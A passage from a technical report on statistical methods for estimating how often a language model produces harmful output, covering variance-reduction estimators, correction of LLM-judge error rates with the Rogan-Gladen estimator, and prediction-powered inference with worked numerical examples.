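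Importance weights also limit how much any potential can reduce the variance, because the weights vary even when the potential's guesses are perfect. In the toy case from the previous section, where half of the proposal's draws were harmful, an exact potential with a coefficient of 1 would leave the variance almost unchanged. A coefficient of about one half would remove nearly all of it, because it averages the original estimator, which gets its value from the harmful draws, with the potential estimator, which gets its value from the harmless ones.

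### Events that a single token settles

Exact conditioning is possible when one token decides the outcome. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on electronic health records (EHR), with each patient's history represented as a sequence of coded events. The model generates many continuations of a patient's record, and the share that contain the token for, say, a dangerous sodium level estimates the patient's risk of that event.

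One of their two estimators, SCOPE, adds up the probability of the outcome token at every step until the outcome occurs. In Re and colleagues' terms, its potential is 0 until the outcome token appears and 1 afterwards. SCOPE is unbiased, but the sum can exceed 1 and can have a higher variance than plain sampling. If the outcome had a 30% chance at each of ten steps, SCOPE's variance would be about 20 times that of plain sampling.

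The other, REACH, bans the outcome token. The model generates a continuation without it, and the evaluator records the probability pₜ that the token would have had at each step. The estimate from one continuation is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

With probabilities of 1%, 5% and 2% at three steps, this gives 7.8%. In the example with ten 30% chances, every continuation gives the same value, 97.2%.

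REACH can never have a higher variance than plain sampling. Each step can be treated as two draws, with a coin toss of probability pₜ deciding whether the outcome occurs and a separate draw picking some other token to continue the record. The overall probability that at least one toss succeeds equals the probability of the outcome in ordinary generation. The formula above gives the probability of at least one success conditional on the outcome-free record. REACH therefore conditions the whole yes-or-no result on one body of information, as Blackwell's inequality requires, whereas SCOPE conditions each step on its own prefix.

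Solo and colleagues tested both estimators on 11 outcomes in one hospital dataset and 10 of the same outcomes in another. They counted how many tokens each method needed to rank patients by risk almost as well as 100 plain continuations did. The estimators reduced token use by a median factor of 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the method and dataset, and by a factor of more than 80 for two rare blood abnormalities in the first dataset. These factors compare token use at similar ranking accuracy, so they don't translate directly into reductions in variance.

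Neither method helped with estimating admissions to intensive care in the first dataset. Solo and colleagues explain that earlier events in the record usually signal an admission, so little uncertainty remains by the final token. The same can happen when the first few words of a tested model's answer largely determine that it will be harmful, because conditioning on the last step removes only the randomness that remains after the earlier steps.

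Estimating how often a known phrase appears is slightly harder. At each position, the evaluator computes the probability that the phrase starts there and continues to its end, which takes extra model evaluations for every token of the phrase. Re and colleagues suggest using this method for forbidden keywords and unsafe API calls. They tested 7,647 ordinary phrases on GPT-2. For the 3,700 whose variance ratio they could estimate well enough, the method needed a median of 1.2% of plain sampling's computation to match its precision. The reduction in computation was largest for rare phrases. In their test of expected counts, the method needed more computation than plain sampling for the most common phrases.

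### Harm judged on a whole response

A judge usually needs to read the full response, not just a single token or phrase, to decide whether it is harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact harmful-output rate for one prompt as the sum of the model's probabilities for all continuations of a given length that the judge labels harmful. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, there are too many continuations to enumerate.

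One method approximates the total probability of harmful responses with a tree that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the probability and a maximum number of branches. A judge labels the end of every branch, and the estimate is the sum of the harmful branches' probabilities. When four models always picked their most likely token, none complied with any of 100 harmful requests, but the trees still gave a harmful probability of 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model.

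This estimate has no sampling noise, but it can leave out much of the probability. If the tree keeps 95% of the probability at each step, it may cover as little as 36% after 20 steps. The harmful share of the rest is unknown, so the estimate is a lower bound on the judged rate at that length. Even with two branches per step, 20 steps produce about a million continuations to judge. Potentials avoid the bias from dropped branches because they adjust complete, normally sampled responses.

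Re and colleagues didn't test potentials on harm verdicts. Computing the expected next guess would require a guess for every possible next token, which would take a lot of compute if a neural classifier supplied the guesses. It would also require the judge's verdict on every prefix, as if the response had ended there, because the model could stop at any point.

Both problems have workarounds that keep the estimate unbiased. The potential can leave the current guess unchanged for all but the 20 most likely next tokens, so the classifier has to score only those. For a response that stops, the evaluator can use the classifier's guess when computing the surprises, then subtract them all from a single real verdict. This reduces variance less, because the difference between the classifier's last guess and the verdict stays in the estimate.

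### Access to the probabilities

Potentials, SCOPE and REACH need the tested model's next-token probabilities along each sampled response. REACH also requires the ability to ban a token and continue from the middle of a response. Anyone who runs an open model can do all of this. None of these methods works with a commercial service that returns only text, but a service that lists the 20 most likely tokens would be enough for the simplified potential above. Dorman and colleagues' chains need no probabilities, but the evaluator must be able to have the model continue a partly written response.

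The probabilities must also match the settings that produced the responses. In the first-token example, sampling at temperature 0.5 would cut the share of complying responses from 10% to 1.2% and the harmful rate to 0.8%. If the evaluator samples at 0.5 but computes the average guess from probabilities at temperature 1, the surprises no longer average zero, and the corrected estimate comes out at 5% instead of 0.8%.

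## Correcting the rate with measured judge error rates

Better sampling and the judge's probabilities make the estimate of p more precise, but they leave the gap between p and θ. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can remove that gap with algebra. Solving the equation that links the two rates, p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false positive rate, for θ gives

θ = (p − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

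The numerator is the judged rate minus what that rate would be if the model never produced harmful output. The denominator, J from here on, is the increase in the judged rate when the true rate goes from 0 to 100%. In the running example, J is 0.85, so the corrected rate is (9.25% − 5%)/0.85 = 5%, which equals the true rate.

This adjustment, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It fails when J is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test then flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so the share of flags carries no information about the true rate.

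If the evaluator knows both error rates exactly, the corrected rate is a linear function of the judged rate and is therefore unbiased. Dividing by J also divides the standard error by J, raising it from 0.29 to 0.34 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the 4.25-point bias that the correction removes. An evaluator using only human labels would need a sample of about 4,100 to reach the same standard error.

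### Error rates estimated from labels

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from the human-labelled set. The estimated sensitivity is the share of harmful responses in the set that the judge flags, and the estimated false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. In the example, a random sample of 500 responses contains about 25 harmful and 475 harmless ones.

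To find the variance, we ask how far a small error in each input moves the result. An error of one point in the judged rate moves the corrected rate by 1/J points, an error in the false positive rate moves it by (1 − θ)/J the other way, and an error in the sensitivity moves it by θ/J, also the other way. The three errors are independent, so their variances add. With s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate, n for the number of judge-only responses, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless labelled responses,

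variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Edwards and colleagues credit this formula to the 1978 paper too. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) proves that the estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the true rate as all three samples grow.

| Measured quantity | Its standard error | Multiplied by | Contribution | Share of variance |
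|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, 10,000 responses | 0.29 points | 1.18 | 0.34 points | 8% |
| False positive rate, 475 responses | 1.00 points | 1.12 | 1.12 points | 84% |
| Sensitivity, 25 responses | 6.00 points | 0.06 | 0.35 points | 8% |
| Corrected rate | | | 1.22 points | 100% |

The corrected rate is less precise than an estimate made directly from the 500 human labels, which has a standard error of 0.97 points. The correction requires an estimate of the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. That share is 5%, the same as the harmful rate, and only 475 labels are available to measure it, so its standard error is about as large. The formula then multiplies that error by 1.12. The sensitivity is far more uncertain, but it adds little error because so few responses are harmful.

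More judge-only responses reduce only the first term. With an unlimited number of them, the standard error would still be 1.17 points.

Edwards and colleagues give a real example with the same weakness. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The validation study for the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

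### Where to spend extra judge calls

Replacing verdicts with the judge's probability of "harmful" on the 10,000 judge-only responses would lower the standard error only from 1.22 to 1.20 points. Using the probability on the labelled responses as well lowers the standard error to 0.70 points, well below that of the human labels. The average probability over the harmless labelled responses is an unbiased estimate of the false positive rate, and in the example its variance is about a third of that of the average verdict.

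If the judge's probabilities are hidden, the evaluator can collect eight verdicts on each labelled response and average them. This takes 3,500 extra calls and brings the standard error to 0.81 points. Using those calls to grade new responses without human labels would bring it to 1.21. The gain depends on how random the judge is. For a judge that nearly always repeats its verdict, like the one Latif and colleagues used, only more human labels would help.

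### Bias from the ratio and from clipping

Once the error rates are estimates, the corrected rate is a ratio of two noisy numbers, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an approximation for the resulting bias:

bias ≈ [θ × s(1 − s)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

In the example this bias is 0.01 points, about a hundredth of the standard error. It becomes a problem with few labels and a poor judge, because the estimated J can then be close to zero, which makes the corrected rate enormous. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, where the judges had sensitivities and specificities of 60% to 80%, the estimator was noticeably biased with about 20 labels. A low harmful rate can also make it impossible to estimate the sensitivity. At a true rate of 1%, a random set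 of 500 labels contains five harmful responses on average, but about one set in 150 contains none.

The corrected rate can also fall below 0 or above 1. It is negative when the judge flags a smaller share of the tested responses than of the labelled harmless ones. Rosin and colleagues got a negative estimate from a survey of people without symptoms in North Carolina. They use the usual remedy, which is to clip estimates outside the range to 0 or 1.

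Clipping never makes an estimate less accurate, because it only moves impossible values toward the true rate. But it raises the average estimate. Suppose the tested model never produces anything harmful, and the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and estimates its false positive rate from 500 labelled harmless responses. About half of the unclipped estimates are then negative, and the clipped estimates average about 0.47%. If the true rate is 1%, roughly a fifth of the unclipped estimates are negative, and the clipped estimates average about 1.13%.

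In simulations by Rosin and colleagues, their estimator was also too high when the prevalence was at most 5% and the specificity at most 95%, largely because of clipping. Safety evaluations often fall in that range. An evaluator who averages results over several test runs, or subtracts one from another, should calculate with the unclipped values and clip only the final figure.

### What a weak judge costs

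Dividing by J² makes the correction very sensitive to judge quality. In the next table, the true rate stays at 5%, with 10,000 judge-only responses and 500 random labels.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.895 | 0.24 points | 0.54 points |
| 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.34 points | 1.22 points |
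| 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.61 points | 2.60 points |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 2.46 points | 11.2 points |

With the judge in the last row, the corrected rate is a worse estimate than the one from the human labels, even if the error rates are known perfectly. In the first row, the corrected rate is as precise as an estimate from about 1,600 human labels. But the judge's errors nearly cancel in that row, so the raw judged rate would be even better, with a standard error of 0.22 points.

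In a test on real data, Chen and colleagues used two weak judge models to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, so J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen estimator always contained the true preference rate, but their average width was 76 to 96 percentage points out of a possible 100.

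### A confidence interval and a rule for choosing labels

The variance formula fails in small samples when an observed error rate is zero. If the judge flags none of the harmless labelled responses, f(1 − f) is zero, and the formula includes no uncertainty about the false positive rate. With a true false positive rate of 0.5%, this happens in about 9% of samples of 475 harmless responses.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by using an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 for disease prevalence. Before applying the formula, they add one flagged and one unflagged response to each of the two labelled groups, and about two of each to the judge-only set. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. If every observed rate in the running example equalled its true value, the 95% interval would run from 2.5% to 7.6%, compared with 3.1% to 6.9% for the human labels alone.

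Simulations tested the interval using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, 1,000 judge-only responses and 200 labels, half from each class. The true rate ranged from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions at each setting. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every setting. The usual interval around the raw judged rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out.

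Labels needn't be split evenly between the classes, and Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing them. In the terms used here, with harmful responses as the positive class, it is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. The evaluator estimates the two error rates from a pilot, for example ten labelled responses of each class, and then collects the remaining labelled responses in the recommended proportion. In simulations, this gave shorter intervals than splitting the labelled responses evenly between the classes.

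For the running example, the rule gives a sample of 63 harmful and 437 harmless responses. The standard error is then 1.23 points, compared with 1.58 for 250 of each and 1.22 for a random sample. The rule sets the number of harmful responses too high because it uses the judged rate in place of the true rate, and the judged rate here is nearly twice the true one. The best split, 34 harmful and 466 harmless, has a standard error less than 0.01 points below that of a random sample.

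Evaluators also don't know which responses are harmful until a person has labelled them. Selecting responses by the judge's verdict helps find harmful ones, because flagged responses are much more likely to be harmful, but it biases the estimated error rates. If labellers in the example received 250 flagged and 250 unflagged responses, the apparent sensitivity would be 99% and the apparent false positive rate 34%, and the corrected rate would be −38%. An evaluator who selects by verdict has to weight each label by one over its selection probability, as in importance sampling.

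### Whether the correction beats human labels

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They defined the true rate as how often people preferred a given model, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six models, they estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the comparisons and corrected the judged rate on the other 90%, repeating this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for every model. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

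That extra noise can put the six models in the wrong order. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw rates never reproduced the human ranking exactly, and the corrected rates did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates already gave the right order in 86% of splits, and correction reduced that to 46%. When Lee and colleagues raised the labelled share to 40%, the corrected rates did better than the raw ones, by 75% to 61%. Applying the same correction to all six models couldn't have changed their order, because the correction is an increasing linear function, so the noise must come from estimating separate error rates for each model.

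They then asked when the correction has lower variance than using the same labels directly, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to have lower variance at even one true rate. At 90%, it has lower variance only for true rates between 17% and 83%. For the judge in the running example, the range is 7.6% to 86.5%, so a true rate of 5% lies just outside it.

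Rare harm is therefore the hard case. The next table applies their condition to a judge with 90% sensitivity.

| True harmful rate | Highest false positive rate at which the correction wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |

At low rates, the judge's false positive rate has to be below roughly 70% of the true rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences. People often disagree on preference tasks like these, so judges may well do better at recognizing plainly harmful text.

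The correction looks much better for comparing two models if the judge has the same error rates on both. The false positive rate then cancels from the numerator:

θ₁ − θ₂ = (p₁ − p₂) / J

Suppose safety training cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, so that the judged rate falls from 9.25% to 5.85%. With 10,000 verdicts per model and one shared set of 500 labels drawn from the first model's responses, the estimated difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 0.52. Using only human labels, 500 per model, would give a standard error of 1.07 points. However, the shared labels measure the judge's error rates on the first model's responses, and safety training could change those rates for the second model.

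### A different share of harmful responses

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does not use the share of labelled responses that are harmful. When the labelled responses are a random sample of the tested responses, that share is an unbiased estimate of θ, so ignoring it wastes information. Chen and colleagues prove that in this case prediction-powered inference, which uses the share, has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect.

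Labelled sets are often not random samples. Evaluators add harmful responses because a random sample contains few, or they reuse old labels for a new model with a different harmful rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains valid in these cases, provided the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in the labelled set and the set being evaluated.

For example, suppose half of the labelled responses are harmful, while the true rate among the tested responses is still 5%. With large samples, four ways of using the labels would give these results:

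| Method | Estimated harmful rate |
|---|---|
| Report the harmful share of the labelled set | 50% |
| Apply the labelled set's harmful shares among flagged and unflagged responses to the new verdicts | 17.4% |
| Subtract the average gap between verdicts and labels, as prediction-powered inference does | 11.75% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5% |

The second method, the calibration estimator, fails because a flagged response is less likely to be harmful when harm is rare. In the labelled set 95% of flagged responses are harmful, but among the tested responses only 49% are. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) proves that, to a first approximation, the estimator's bias grows more slowly with the difference in true rate between the two sets when the classifier is more accurate. Lee and colleagues simulated a tested set with a true rate of 50%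 and labelled sets with true rates between 25% and 75%, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout.

The condition on the error rates can fail even if the judge treats every response exactly as before, because the rates also depend on the mix of responses. The 5% false positive rate in the running example is a weighted average of 59% on borderline responses and 2% on plainly harmless ones. If a new model wrote twice as many borderline responses and fewer plainly harmless ones, the false positive rate would be 8% and the judged rate 12.1%. An evaluator who corrected the judged rate with the old 5% false positive rate would report 8.35%, although the true harmful-output rate is still 5%.

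Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately within groups of similar responses, such as short and long ones, then correcting the rate in each group and averaging the results. This helps if the evaluator can tell in advance which responses are likely to be borderline, for instance from the topic of the prompt. The average has to weight each group by its share of the tested responses, and every group needs enough harmful and harmless labels. If the labelled set has only 25 harmful responses, splitting them equally among five groups would leave only five per group for estimating the sensitivity.

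## Combining a few human labels with many judge verdicts

The Rogan-Gladen estimator does not use the share of human-labelled responses that are harmful. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the tested model's output, the evaluator can start from that share and use the judge's verdicts to reduce its variance.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Write Y for the human label and V for the judge's verdict, both 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Averaged over all responses, V − Y equals p − θ, the bias of the judged rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates p from the judge-only set and this bias from the human-labelled set:

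PPI estimate = average V (judge-only set) − average of V − Y (human-labelled set)

The first average is unbiased for p and the second for p − θ, so their difference is unbiased for θ at any sample size. The estimator doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't make the estimate arbitrarily large in magnitude.

Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, point out that Chaganty, Mussman and Liang had used an equivalent method in 2018 to correct older automatic metrics for text, where it improved data efficiency by only about 10%.

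With n judge-only responses and m labelled ones, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(V − Y)/m

In the running example, the judge disagrees with the human label on 5.25% of responses (4.75% false alarms and 0.5% misses), and Var(V − Y) is 0.0507. The standard error is 1.05 percentage points, which is better than the Rogan-Gladen estimator's 1.22 but worse than the 0.97 from the 500 human labels alone. The judge's mistakes are slightly more common than harmful responses, so its average error is at least as hard to measure as the harmful rate.

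### Choosing how much weight the verdicts get

The PPI formula can be rearranged to start from the human labels:

PPI estimate = average Y + (average V in the judge-only set − average V in the human-labelled set)

The bracket is the difference between two estimates of p, so its mean is zero. It is a control variate, like the potentials used with next-token probabilities, and the evaluator can multiply it by any fixed coefficient λ without introducing bias. The version with a tuned λ is called PPI++.

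Suppose the labelled set happens to contain 28 harmful responses (5.6%) and 52 flagged ones (10.4%), while the judge flags 9.25% of the judge-only set. The flag rate is 1.15 points higher in the labelled set, so that set probably has too many harmful responses as well. PPI subtracts the full 1.15 points, which gives an estimate of 4.45%. This overcorrects, because only about half of flagged responses are harmful. Scaling the correction by λ = 0.46 gives 5.07%.

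The coefficient with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(Y, V)/Var(V) × n/(n + m)

For yes-or-no verdicts, the ratio of covariance to variance is the harmful share of flagged responses minus the harmful share of unflagged ones. In the example, this difference is 48.65% − 0.55%, or 48.1 percentage points, so the best λ is 0.46.

| Coefficient λ | Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human labels only | 0.97 points |
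| 0.46 | PPI++ with the best coefficient | 0.76 points |
| 1 | PPI | 1.05 points |
| 1.18 | Rogan-Gladen | 1.22 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator belongs in this table because, in large samples, it behaves like the choice λ = 1/J. This gives a short proof of the result by Chen and colleagues that PPI has the lower variance when the labelled set is a random sample. The variance is a parabola in λ, so it increases as λ moves above its best value. That best value is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1, which is the λ that PPI uses. For a judge better than chance, 1/J is at least 1, so the Rogan-Gladen variance is at least as high as PPI's.

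The parabola also shows that plain PPI beats the human labels alone only if the best λ is above one half. In the example, the best λ is just below that, though any λ between 0 and about 0.92 would still beat the labels alone.

### Averaging the expected label

Chen and colleagues reach the same precision by another route, which also works for judges that return scores. Write μ(V) for the expected human label given the verdict, E[Y | V]. In the example μ is 0.4865 for a flagged response and 0.0055 for an unflagged one. Their efficient estimator is

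average of μ(V) over all n + m responses + average of Y − μ(V) over the m labelled responses

The first average resembles Rao-Blackwellization because it replaces each label with its conditional expectation. The law of total variance splits the label's variance of 0.0475 into 0.0281 within the flagged and unflagged groups and 0.0194 between them. If the evaluator knew μ exactly, the first average alone would be unbiased and have a standard error of only 0.14 points.

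In practice, μ is unknown. The judge computes its own probability g, but we can learn how its verdicts relate to human labels only by collecting labels. Any error in the estimate of μ carries over directly into the first average, which is why the calibration estimator gave 17.4% when half of the labelled responses were harmful.

The second average removes that error. For any function μ fixed in advance, the first average adds the mean of μ and the second subtracts it, leaving the mean of Y, which is θ. With μ from that labelled set and 500 new random labels, the expected estimate is 5% and the standard error is 0.89 points. A poor μ makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

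If the evaluator instead computes the two harmful shares from the same 500 labels, the residuals Y − μ(V) sum to zero within each group. The correction is then zero, and the estimator reduces to the calibration estimator from the previous section, applied to a labelled set for which it is valid. The correction matters when μ comes from other data or from a model that smooths over many score values.

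The variance of the efficient estimator is easy to read:

0.0281/500 + 0.0194/10,500

The evaluator divides the part of the label variance that the verdicts explain by 10,500, the total number of responses, and the rest by 500, the number with human labels. The sum corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.76 points, the same as with PPI++. Unlimited verdicts would lower this only to 0.75 points, and using 2,000 verdicts instead of 10,000 would raise it to 0.80.

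Chen and colleagues derive the estimator from its efficient influence function. An influence function describes how far each observation moves an estimate in large samples, and the efficient one has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve under the stated assumptions. For this problem it is

μ(V) − θ + (L/π) × (Y − μ(V))

L is 1 for a labelled response and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the evaluator has a response labelled. PPI corresponds to setting μ(V) = V, which treats every flagged response as certainly harmful. PPI++ fits a straight line to μ. Because a yes-or-no verdict has only two values, a line can fit μ exactly, so using one does not increase the large-sample variance of the best-tuned PPI++. Maximum likelihood with unrestricted error rates has the same large-sample variance.

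### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

None of these estimators needs a model of the judge's errors. The judge may miss harmful responses on an entire topic or flag long answers too often. If the evaluator draws the labelled set at random from the tested responses, such errors will, on average, be as common in the labelled set as in the tested responses overall.

That condition rules out reusing labels from another model. Suppose safety training cuts the true rate from 5% to 1%, the judge's error rates stay the same, and the evaluator combines verdicts on the new model with labels from the old one. PPI converges to 1.6%, and PPI++ with λ = 0.46 converges to 3.4% because it relies more on the old labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 1%.

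As with potentials, the evaluator has to set λ or μ in advance or fit it on other data. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, the first version of their paper, that fitting λ on the same labels creates a bias of order 1/m and adds some variance, while setting labels aside for the fit leaves fewer for the estimate. Cross-fitting avoids the bias and still uses every label in the estimate.

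This precaution is hardly necessary for yes-or-no verdicts. The harmful share among flagged labelled responses is unbiased, and so is the share among unflagged ones, so fitting λ from those shares introduces no bias except in the very rare sample where one group is empty. Fitting λ raises the standard error in the example by less than 1%.

Evaluators often revise the judge's instructions until its verdicts match a set of human labels. This kind of fitting is less visible and can do more damage. If they then use the same labels for PPI, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction will tend to be too small. The estimate should use labels that nobody consulted while writing the instructions.

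### Using the judge's probability

The evaluator can replace V with g, the judge's probability of "harmful", in both sets. For a given response, V averages to g whatever the human label is, so the switch leaves the covariance with the label at 0.0404. It also lowers the variance of the judge's score from 0.0839 to 0.0497, which makes g a better control variate than V. The best λ rises to 0.77, and the standard error drops from 0.76 to 0.57 points, about what 1,460 human labels would give on their own.

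As with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, nearly all of this gain comes from the labelled responses. Using g only on those responses gives a standard error of 0.59 points, while using it only in the judge-only set leaves it at 0.76. Averaging eight verdicts on each labelled response instead gives 0.62 points.

When the judge's score can take several values, the expected label may not be a linear function of the score, and PPI++ may no longer be efficient. Chen and colleagues simulated judges that rate answers 1, 2 or 3, where each answer has a continuous quality score. Average quality was 1 for answers rated 1, 2 for answers rated 2, and between 3 and 9, depending on the simulation, for answers rated 3. Intervals from every corrected method remained valid. Estimating a separate average for each rating or fitting a flexible curve helped more as the average for the top rating moved further from a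 straight line.

The running example exaggerates this effect. All responses with g = 0.90 are harmful and all the others are harmless, so an estimator that learned this would have a standard error of 0.21 points, as if people had labelled all 10,500 responses. Real scores don't separate harmful from harmless responses this cleanly, and with only about 25 harmful labels a flexible curve could easily fit noise.

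The judge-only set is used only to get the average of the judge's score. In some settings an evaluator can get that average by generating the score repeatedly instead, so the set isn't needed. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for small maths benchmarks. The tested model compares pairs of solutions written by other models, and a regression predicts from those comparisons whether the tested model's own answer is right. The estimator subtracts this prediction and adds back its average over repeated comparisons on the same problem.

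The method reduces variance only if the comparisons carry information about the particular answer beyond what the problem provides. Dong and colleagues argue that they do, because the tested model produces both the comparisons and the answer. This argument seems insufficient, because two independent calls to one model share the problem but not the random draw. A safety evaluator could meet the condition by having the judge grade the labelled response, then grade further responses to the same prompt to obtain the average verdict. That would reduce the variance within prompts, W, but not the variance between them.

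### Tests with weak judges

In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, about 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 responses had human labels, and the true rate ranged from 10% to 90%. For all the corrected estimators, about 90% of the 90% intervals contained the true rate, as intended. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave intervals typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. With both at 60%, the lowest value tested, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide.

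Part of the advantage over PPI arises because PPI does poorly with weak judges. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is right 70% of the time in each class, V − Y has a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the label. PPI's estimate is then noisier than one from the human labels alone. None of the simulated rates was as low as the 5% in the running example.

In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, the 90% intervals from PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true preference rate close to 90% of the time. The PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, still far narrower than the Rogan-Gladen intervals. The interval around the raw judged rate contained the true rate almost always for one combination of judge and models and never for several others.

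The comparison omits the obvious baseline, an interval computed from the human labels alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels in each test would give an interval at most 26 points wide. The judges were so weak that using them could add almost no precision, even with the best method, and at this sample size the intervals that used their verdicts were slightly wider than those from the labels alone.

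### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as a factor. If a method has half the variance of the human labels alone, it is worth twice as many labels. With unlimited verdicts, the best-tuned PPI++ achieves

factor = 1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. They prove that no unbiased estimator can do better with the same yes-or-no data, as long as it draws labels uniformly at random and doesn't model how labels and verdicts depend on the prompt. In the running example ρ² is 0.41, so the factor is at most 1.7.

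The paper's main theorem covers judges that agree with the human label at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task. For these judges, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. The theorem is meant for new models that outperform the judge, on tasks where judging is about as hard as performing, such as multiple-choice questions, where answering and judging require the same knowledge.

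In a safety test, the tested model "succeeds" when its response is harmless, so the theorem applies when the judge's overall error rate is at least as high as the harmful rate, θ. A program that called every response harmless would have an error rate of exactly θ, so the theorem covers any judge that is no more accurate than that program. Recognizing harm may be much easier than the tasks Dorner and colleagues had in mind, but when harm is rare, even a good judge can fail to do better than this program. The judge in the running example disagrees with people on 5.25% of responses, and 5% of responses are harmful, so the limit applies.

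The next table gives the largest possible factor for judges with 90% sensitivity.

| True harmful rate | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

At low rates, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity times the harmful share of flagged responses. That share is small when false alarms outnumber real harm, so the verdicts provide little information about which responses are harmful. Even the better judge in the table saves only about 14% of the labels at a true rate of 0.1%.

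Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to more accurate judges and to judges that return probabilities. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit becomes 2/ε. If the judge returns probabilities, the limit for PPI++ is still 2 as long as the judge's scores, once recalibrated against human labels, agree with those labels on average no more often than the tested model succeeds. The factor of 2.9 that g achieves in the running example doesn't contradict this, because recalibrated scores would agree perfectly with the labels there.

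A high agreement rate guarantees nothing. A judge that flagged a random 5% of responses would agree with people 90.5% of the time and report the correct rate of 5%, yet its verdicts would save no labels. In the first version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues propose averaging sensitivity and specificity instead. In this report's notation, their bounds on ρ² are

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J

The bounds in the running example, 0.14 and 0.85, are too far apart to be of much use, and the lower one approaches zero as harm becomes rare. Estimating ρ² directly from a pilot set of labels is better.

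Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. When Llama-3.1-405B gave probabilities instead of single answers, the factor rose for every tested model, but it exceeded 2 only for models weaker than the judge. Neither benchmark measures harmful output, so the results are mainly useful as a warning that a judge with 80% to 85% accuracy may save far fewer than half the labels.

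### Choosing which responses people label

The limit assumes that labellers see a random sample. An evaluator can do better by having the judge grade every response first, then sending labellers more of the responses whose human labels are hard to predict. The estimate stays unbiased if every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the evaluator divides each labelled response's residual by that chance, as the factor L/π does in the influence function.

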